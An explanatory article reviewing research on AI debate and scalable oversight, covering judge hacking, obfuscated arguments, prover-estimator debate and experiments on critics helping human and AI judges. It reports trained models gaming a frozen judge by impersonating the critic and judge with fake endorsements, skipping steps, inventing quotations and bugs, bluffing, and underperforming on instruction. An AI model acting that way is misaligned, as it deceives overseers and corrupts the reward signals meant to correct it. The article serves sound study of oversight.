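Without a critic, the generator learned to write the other participants' parts. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for typing the rest. The generator assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may receive it partway through the pile.

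After its solution, the generator wrote that "Bob can't find flaws". The instructions call the critic Bob, but this run had no critic. The generator also described how the judge supposedly reacted, adding "Logic is clean". The real judge repeated the generator's argument approvingly and accepted the answer.

Such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The generator also learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge was frozen, the solutions it read must have caused this change.

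The generator's skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when rewards came from the judge than when they were based on known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge makes similar errors from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the generator's behavior on many others.

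With a critic present, the generator still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation tactic, which works poorly when a real opponent can contradict the fake endorsement.

### How the critic wins, and the word limit

The critic made some good objections. In one problem, the generator had to minimize the product of two quantities that add up to 8. It worked out a lower limit for one of them and assumed this value was attainable. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that it wasn't, because an equation that needed three positive roots would have only one real root at that value. The judge checked this and ruled against the solution.

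But the critic also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. In another example, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself on a special case, but the judge worked through that case and rejected the claim.

Instructing the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. Conceding earns the critic little reward in this game, and under both prompts it conceded often early in training but rarely by the end.

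The researchers limited all of these critics to 50, 100 or 150 words after early trials in which the critic won by writing more. In a commentary on the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in those trials. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for any attack.

The prompt sets the word limit, and a penalty grows with the number of words over it. Runs with different limits had similar peaks, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and occasionally dominated the game. The limit applies only to the text the judge sees, so the critic can still reason at length in private.

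A short limit also rules out some honest objections. The critic could explain the impossible minimum in a few sentences, but a flaw that depends on several distant steps may take a page to explain. Cutting the critique short then favors the generator for a reason unrelated to correctness. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players, and that finding less restrictive rules is important.

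Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may struggle to convince the judge. The researchers trained two further critics using the known answers and a frozen generator. One only had to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned this reasonably well. The other had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too noisy to learn from. Either way, a more knowledgeable critic wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

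Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic's dishonesty matters less than it might seem, because after training the developer keeps only the generator's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to an attorney who argues one side as strongly as possible, and they accept lying if it leads to correct and well-behaved solutions. But false objections that succeed weaken the generator's training signal. And because one model plays both roles, the developer will deploy the same parameters that were trained to bluff. The experiment didn't test whether the bluffing carries over to other tasks.

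### A weaker judge and one more turn

To test a judge that can't solve the problems itself, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. They then compared three arrangements: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and the generator's reply.

Each added turn made the judge more reliable and the generator more accurate. With the reply, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's had with a single critique. This suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting point. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply.

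In the debates, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed when it had only the critique. When the generator could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics.

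In one example, the critic urged the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge rightly accepted the solution. A reply like this can expose an empty objection, but a forceful reply could also lead the judge to dismiss a valid one.

Some of these tactics would be easy to stop. A program could search the solution for any words the critic quotes and reject the critique if they aren't there. RLAC uses a similar validity constraint when it checks that a biography makes the disputed claim. This check wouldn't catch a false claim about what a step implies.

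### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could overcome mildly bad intentions. They told the generator to produce a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, often clumsily. One solution examined five cases, found no valid answer in any of them, and still gave 1024 as the answer, while another included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

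Training then taught the generator to ignore the instruction. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but peaked at a similar level, both with and without a critic. The researchers think solving the problem is an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Without a critic, the generator learned to ignore the instruction over about the first fifth of training, then began to hack the weakened judge.

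The critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. It invented arithmetic errors and bluffed often, and training did not correct this because the false objections earned reward. The judge became less reliable, but the generator's accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as without these instructions.

A prompt is easier to override than a tendency a model has learned. A model can also resist training on some subjects but not others. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters told to underperform on one topic recovered slowly on it, especially in longer debates.

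### Why another critic won with spurious objections

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. In that experiment too, one model played both generator and critic on mathematics problems before a weaker judge, and the generator became more accurate. But the judge became less reliable, because the critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example as falling short of a complete proof. In four-turn debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

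| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability |
| Private reasoning | Not deliberately shortened | At most 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
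| Judge's reliability | Stable for much longer | Fell |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose and held | Rose |

The critic also spoke last in the main Gemini runs, so speaking last can't fully explain the difference. The word limit is a more likely cause, since 768 tokens leaves room for several hundred words of rhetoric, and the Gemini critic also came to dominate when it had no limit. The judge's ability probably matters too, since the same trend was slower and milder when the Qwen model also served as the judge.

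Kenton and colleagues emphasize how difficult the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy may then have come from learning to solve familiar problems with shorter reasoning, which is easier than learning new mathematics. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

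The generator in the Qwen experiment could improve while the judge got worse because training still favors right answers as long as the signal p − f stays above zero. Its improvement therefore doesn't rule out a later collapse like the one in the Gemini runs without a word limit.

### Whether a critic only delays the hacking

A skeptic could accept all these results and still doubt that a critic solves the problem, because the reward still comes from the same fallible judge and answers that fool it still exist. On this view, the critic only makes those answers harder to find, and a generator that is stronger or trained for longer will eventually find them. Training the two models against each other also adds no information about which answers are right, since the critic, like the generator, learns only from the judge's verdicts.

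Kenton and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless something prevents it. They reply that a critic can prevent this because it adapts. When the generator finds a trick, the critic is rewarded for pointing it out, so the trick may stop earning reward.

Suppose the judge accepts a wrong solution with a fake endorsement 95% of the time and an honest, correct solution 85% of the time. Training then favors the wrong solution. If a critic exposes the fake endorsement, the wrong solution's acceptance rate might fall to 30%, while the critic's quibbles might lower the correct solution's rate to 80%. The generator now gets more reward for the correct solution, so the critic has changed which answer is best for the generator rather than only making the wrong one hard to find.

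This reply works only for tricks that the judge can recognize once someone points them out. If the judge still accepts the fake 90% of the time after hearing the critic, the skeptic is right, and more training will make matters worse. The critic's own tricks raise the same problem, because the generator had no turn to expose them in the main Gemini runs, which relied on the word limit instead.

The Gemini experiment is encouraging because impersonation, the most blatant trick, did not become common when the critic could answer it. But Kenton and colleagues don't yet know in detail which tricks the critic suppresses, or why accuracy levels off below what training with known answers achieves. So it is hard to predict whether accuracy would stay at that level in a much longer run or with a much stronger generator.

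## Flaws that exist but that the critic cannot show

A critic can keep a trick from being rewarded only if it can show the arbiter what is wrong. When it can't, the generator wins, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the work is correct.

Suppose half of a generator's outputs are correct, and the critic wins against 70% of the flawed ones and 10% of the correct ones. An output that survives is then correct 75% of the time. Now suppose the flaws are subtler, and the critic wins against only 5% of the flawed outputs but still 10% of the correct ones. A surviving output is then correct 49% of the time, slightly less than the 50% without a critic, because the critic has removed more correct outputs than flawed ones.

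Running the critic again helps only if it missed the flaw by chance. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of exposing the flaw, twenty attempts expose it 64% of the time. More attempts don't help if the critic is incapable of finding it. When no attempt finds the flaw, a developer without ground truth can't tell whether the critic missed it by chance or is incapable of finding it.

### Recognizing a flaw and explaining it

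A critic may also recognize flaws that it cannot explain. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues distinguished between generating an answer, recognizing that an answer contains a flaw, and explaining the flaw in a critique. They trained one model on all three tasks, so its knowledge of an answer's flaws should be the same in each. To measure recognition, they asked the model whether an answer had a flaw and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". To measure explanation, they had it write a critique.

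When a model recognizes flaws better than it avoids them, a developer can have it write several answers and keep the one it rates soundest. Supervision is harder when the model recognizes flaws better than it explains them, because it assigns a high probability to "yes, this is flawed" but gives no reason that a person could check. Rewarding the generator according to that probability alone would turn the critic back into a reward model, with all the blind spots that the critic was supposed to expose.

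Besides summarization, Saunders and colleagues used tasks where a program could check both the answer and the critique. When the model added two six-digit numbers, for example, a critique had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. In a logic puzzle, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula held, and a critique had to name a clause that didn't. Such critiques are very easy to check, so any remaining difficulty lies in finding them.

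Larger models were better at criticizing their own answers on most tasks, even though their answers were harder to criticize. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of larger models narrowing the gap between recognizing flaws and explaining them. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques.

Those models learned by imitating human critiques and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap in 2022 is weak evidence of its size today. More recently, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with known answers. These critics learned to tell whether a solution was correct more easily than they learned to convince the judge of their assessment, which is consistent with such a gap but doesn't prove it.

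### One bad step in a hundred

A critic may be unable to show a flaw because of the argument itself rather than a weakness in the critic. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about physics problems. They picked judges who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would find the debated problems hard.

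Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, when debaters dodged questions, the researchers introduced a format that forced each side to state its claims and objections explicitly. They had no remedy for one strategy, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step contained the error.

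Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the conclusion follows only if every step is right. Every step looks sound until someone examines it closely. Checking one step at random finds the error 1% of the time. The table shows what happens with more checks, for a judge who initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have one bad step or none.

| Different steps checked | Chance of finding the error | Judge's confidence in the argument if every check passes |
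|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

In the debate about counting primes, Bob could catch Alice's error quickly because he always knew which half of the range contained the false count. Here, if he always knew which half contained the bad step, he could find it in only seven rounds of halving. But he knows only that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has worked out the answer another way. If he guesses the half in each round, his chance of reaching the bad step is again about 1%.

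An honest debater defending a sound 100-step argument is in a very similar position. The opponent says there is an error but can't say where, and every step the judge checks is right, compared with almost every step in the dishonest case. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way for the judge to tell these cases apart without checking most of the steps.

When the critic can't reliably find the flawed step, opposed rewards reward the generator for writing long arguments. If the critic picks a step at random and the arbiter makes no mistakes, an argument with one error in ten steps earns 0.9 on average. With one error in a thousand steps, it earns 0.999, almost as much as a correct argument. This can happen without the generator intending to deceive, because training favors whichever arguments the critic fails to refute.

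### Building an argument without knowing where it fails

It may seem odd that the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic that shows how this can happen. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be some other claim that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater asserts two things:

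A

if A, then F

In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, the second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain claim. This gives four assertions, one of them false, then eight, and so on. After seven rounds there are 128, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

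A judge would probably notice if a claim had nothing to do with the question, so in practice a dishonest debater chooses claims that an honest debater might also make. A suitable claim is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they studied. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the errors, so their work is better evidence that such arguments exist than of how often they would succeed.

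Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false. But he cannot always tell which, because if he could, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and that is far beyond his abilities.

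Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test, so failing to find an error in the opponent's argument means little. The physics arguments were more troublesome because they had no such feature to point to. The honest ones were also long, and two of them had about 30 parts each with less than half written out. They were fragile too, because the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a part to side with the honest debater.

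The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that the opponent's way of arguing is suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may come from a feeling, built up over hundreds of problems, that this approach makes things messy. Economists might distrust the argument for a tax reform for the same kind of reason. Debate suits knowledge that someone can lay out in steps, and much of what an expert or an AI has learned from examples may not take that form.

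Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if random checking would reveal whether it is wrong. This holds if the argument is short enough to check almost completely, or if it is robust, meaning it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion. They believe many important decisions can't rest on arguments of either kind.

### Perfect players

The problem was surprising partly because debate had a mathematical guarantee. Irving and colleagues treated debate as a game in computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a manageable amount of memory, even if it would take an extremely long time.

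A board game shows why watching one debate might be enough. Proving that White can win from a certain position might require examining a vast number of possible games. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a spectator only has to watch that one game to see who wins.

The theorem depends on the assumption of perfect play. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to an even larger class of problems by adding cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, a copy of that debater is saved, and the opponent can question the copy later. Because the copy doesn't know how the debate has continued, a debater who keeps changing the meaning of a statement is likely to be caught in a contradiction. But their proof also needed players with unlimited computing power, who would find the bad step whether the argument had a hundred steps or a trillion.

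Barnes and Christiano think the guarantee is far weaker with realistic players. The judge can then trust essentially only conclusions whose proofs are short enough for the players to write out and check in full. The hope had been that the players could establish that an enormous argument was sound by exploring a small part of it.

### Players who can write everything down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the requirement that the honest player have unlimited computing power. In a simple version of the protocol, one player writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other player disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

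The theorem guarantees that an honest player can win with an amount of work that stays manageable as problems grow, even if a dishonest opponent does exponentially more. The number of human judgments also stays constant, however long the argument is. In the 100-step example, the critic would read every step and the person would check one. The protocol also has versions for reasoning that involves chance, where a step has a probability of being right.

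This saves human attention, which is scarce in scalable oversight. But it assumes that the players can produce the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why they often can't. An AI may reach its answer by a short computation in its own terms, while the version that people can judge has far too many steps for the AI to write down. Similarly, a radiologist may recognize a tumor at a glance, but an argument that starts from the brightness of each dot in the image and makes sense to a layperson would be enormous.

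The players would then have to use the short computation as a guide to the long one, breaking the long one into smaller questions and pursuing only a few of them. Obfuscated arguments appear in this kind of debate.

### Estimating instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol for such cases. The prover, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, acts as the critic, but he gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of naming the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly.

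In the flawed argument with 100 steps, Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be right. If Alice doesn't know where the error is, she can't identify a step where his estimate is badly off. Bob can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the error.

By the theorem, an honest player can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, which obfuscation had prevented. But the theorem holds only under certain conditions. The most important is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the probability of the main claim.

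Suppose all 100 steps are right and Alice knows it. Bob can still give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right would be only 37%, so Bob can reject a true conclusion even though his estimate for each step is almost accurate. When a person checks any of the steps, Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point, so a penalty equal to the square of the error is 0.0001.

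An argument based on 100 independent pieces of evidence, any 60 of which are enough, is different. If Bob gives each piece 99%, he has to accept the conclusion. To cast real doubt on it, he would have to lower his estimates to about 60%. Alice could then point to almost any piece of evidence, and the penalty would be 0.16, which is 1,600 times the penalty at 99%.

The protocol therefore protects the judge from false conclusions, but it also makes the judge miss some true ones. Long proofs and programs are often fragile arguments, because a single mistake can ruin the result. A generator that has only a fragile argument for a correct answer may lose, and training would then push it towards questions or answers with more robust support. That is safer than rewarding obfuscation, but it leaves Barnes and Christiano's worry about important decisions largely unresolved.

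Geoffrey Irving, who worked on all three protocols, stresses another condition, called A-provability, which requires Alice to know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without it, stability would be too easy to achieve. Mathematicians can rewrite a computation as a polynomial so that a single error shows up almost everywhere and nearly any random check would find it. In theory, this makes a fragile argument robust, but it doesn't help if Alice can't work out the values that the judge wants to check.

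### Training a prover and an estimator

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play this game. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They debated whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks to reduce errors.

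Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. The estimator learned in every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, while the prover learned only every fifth round. The prover's reward was meant to encourage it to find claims the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct final answers.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated widely. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its word probabilities barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, even though the larger one trained for four days.

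A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model was far from the game in the theorem. The first smaller claim didn't represent the main one, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. Verdicts on smaller claims so weakly related to the main one are little evidence of whether the answer is right.

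Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and learning. They argue that a game may reward honesty at equilibrium without giving models a way to reach that equilibrium. The concern is reasonable, and the flat results illustrate it, but some of their conclusions go further than the evidence. They write that the players converged to strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit anything. They also call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list the small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. The prover had little chance to learn because the main run included at most about 20 updates.

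The experiment also doesn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure how often the prover hid them, and the debates were too short for the deep arguments where the problem arises. They planned to compare the protocol with ordinary debate and with a model that answers directly, but reported no results for either comparison, so it's unclear whether another method would have learned more in the same conditions. They don't regard their results as a refutation of the protocol. They propose first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator by itself until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the two players compete on arguments with hidden flaws.

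Irving thinks experiments on scalable oversight since the original debate paper have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, it is not very reassuring that trained generators have mostly won by cruder means, such as fake endorsements and skipped steps, because a generator does not need a subtle strategy while a crude one works. Irving hopes for more debates with human participants and for problem sets designed to elicit obfuscation.

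### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Irving, now chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They discussed scalable oversight in more depth than any other subject. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected superalignment, which means aligning AI that is much more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement, using a hand signal the two had agreed on.

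The theorems can't settle a disagreement about institutions, but they give Irving some support, because each protocol has required less of the honest player than the one before. The 2018 game required perfect play, doubly-efficient debate required a player able to write out the whole argument, and prover-estimator debate requires one with about as much computing power as its opponent. If this progress continues, overseers might not have to match the AI's abilities.

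The remaining conditions support Yudkowsky's pessimism. Someone has to establish that the arguments are stable, that training is close to equilibrium, and that neither model is holding back. They also have to be willing to stop if any of these checks fails. In mathematics, a developer could plant errors in known proofs and measure how often the critic finds them. For something like the tax reform, even judging whether an argument is stable takes much of the expertise the supervisor lacks.

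## Whether critics improve the judgements of people and weaker models

A critic can be useful even if nobody trains a generator against it. A reviewer can read its objections before giving a verdict, which may make the verdict more accurate. Testing this takes far fewer resources than joint training, and researchers have been doing so since 2022, with mixed results.

### Early experiments with human reviewers

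In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had deliberately made misleading, which is closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. But finding more flaws doesn't by itself show that people got better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

McAleese and colleagues moved to computer code with a critic called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, so that they would know where the errors were. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. People also preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own.

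CriticGPT also invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues had it write many critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code the critique flagged. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they contributed mainly by rejecting false objections.

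Debate looked less promising at first. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and found that the arguments didn't help them. Later experiments found gains when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks once the judge can read the passage too, so some of the gain probably came from the debaters supplying quotations. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone.

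### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether a debate can correct a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it only encouraged exploratory research.

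Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The table shows how often the judges were right. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
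| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Debate improved the judgements of some AI judges, including GPT-5.2, and worsened those of others, so the paper's title is a little too strong.

The result for people is also less firm than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 15 more were right after the debate than before. Another group, apparently of 80 people, questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of this group, but with so few people, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its rise may be a recovery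 from an unlucky start. However, three other groups that read debates also became more accurate, though none of those increases was significant.

Combining people's answers worked better than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues took a vote weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups that discussed the debate among themselves were no more accurate afterwards (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after).

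Discussion could make the AI judges' answers worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had a wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, with varied personas. There, outnumbered judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

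The AI judges had little room to improve because they probably knew most of the facts from their training. To make some judges start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Average accuracy before the debate then fell to about 50%. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not change it for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to give it up if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the first instruction.

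### What the critic must know and the judge must do

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with answers it rated as correct. Their judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer for 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairings, and only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The table gives the gain over a judge that was given only the generator's defense of its answer. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right answers and one for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the answer for itself.

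| Generator and critic | Judge | Gain in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the bottom two pairings, the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. The first gain depends on how the judge's prompt is worded, and a simpler prompt cut it to 7.3 points. Replacing the critic with a second AI that defended an answer did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone.

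Checking an answer was easier than producing one for every model in the experiment, including those in the two pairings where the critic made no difference. This gap therefore doesn't guarantee that a critic will help, because a critic can be much better at checking than at solving and still have no knowledge that the judge lacks.

Where the critic did help, the judge scored within three points of the critic itself, so a developer might wonder why the judge is needed. One answer is that these critics were not rewarded for winning and were free to agree, which made their opinions fairly trustworthy. A critic trained with opposed rewards gains by objecting to everything, so its opinion alone gives the judge no information.

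The same researchers' post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026, adds mathematics problems and reports the change in Youden's index, the difference p − f that determines how well a verdict trains a generator. The index rose significantly in all five pairings where they now found a benefit (two on logic puzzles, two on mathematics and one on code). The post's summary explains the benefit differently from the paper, saying that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability. If the gap between critic and judge is what matters, a developer can help a weak judge by finding a better critic, but if the judge is too weak, no critic will help. In the original five pairings, the critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were either both present or both missing, so the results can't separate their effects.

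*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on a harder task from AI safety research, in which a judge examines a research project's code and decides whether someone has subtly sabotaged it. People do poorly on this task. Adding a debate gave little or no improvement over a single AI judge. Having many agents each investigate one specific way the code might have been sabotaged raised the AUROC by about 0.09. AUROC is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen sabotaged project more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, and guessing would give 0.5. The gain could be due to chance, and the work is still in progress.

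Detecting sabotaged research is close to the work that scalable oversight is meant for, so it is discouraging that debate didn't help. The more promising method divided up the search, which would make sense if finding the sabotage is harder than deciding between two accounts of it.

### Extra turns and stronger critiques

Elasky and colleagues found that letting the generator reply to a critique didn't help the judge more than the critique alone. In the pairings where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues did see a benefit from replies when they weakened the judge and trained the players, so the value of a reply may depend on the judge or on how aggressive the critic is.

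Gould and colleagues, working with the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied both extra turns and stronger critiques. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. That made about 52,500 texts and cost about $500 per question, which is why the main experiment had only 28 questions. For each exchange, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right.

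The researchers could then imitate training without changing any model. To strengthen the generator, they selected the solution that the judge rated highest out of several. To strengthen the critic, they selected the critique that lowered the judge's rating most. They measured how often the selected solution was correct, because training is supposed to improve this. A judge that often makes mistakes can still pick better solutions on average.

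Without a critic, choosing from more solutions to programming problems raised the judge's rating of the chosen solutions but lowered the share of them that were correct, because selection favoured solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the generator think for longer was more useful than debate.

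Choosing the strongest critique instead of a random one made almost no difference overall. A follow-up comment on the post suggests that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging over them made the judge's rating steadier. The researchers warn that their questions may have been too easy, and the selection too mild, to show the benefit of a stronger critic. Sampling also can't reveal tricks that work across many questions, and a trained generator tends to find such tricks.

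One of their examples shows how a strong critique may change a judge's estimate. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. The generator had guessed a formula that matched the single example in the problem. For a network with one central point and two neighbors, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case and accepted the formula, and the judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. When a strong critique gave the correct value as 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

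The correct value is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbor and one to return, and then needs three more on average to reach the other. So the program was wrong and the winning critique correctly rejected it, but the critique's counterexample contained an arithmetic error that the judge didn't correct. The error was harmless here, but an equally confident critique with a made-up number could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

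### Help that repeats the error

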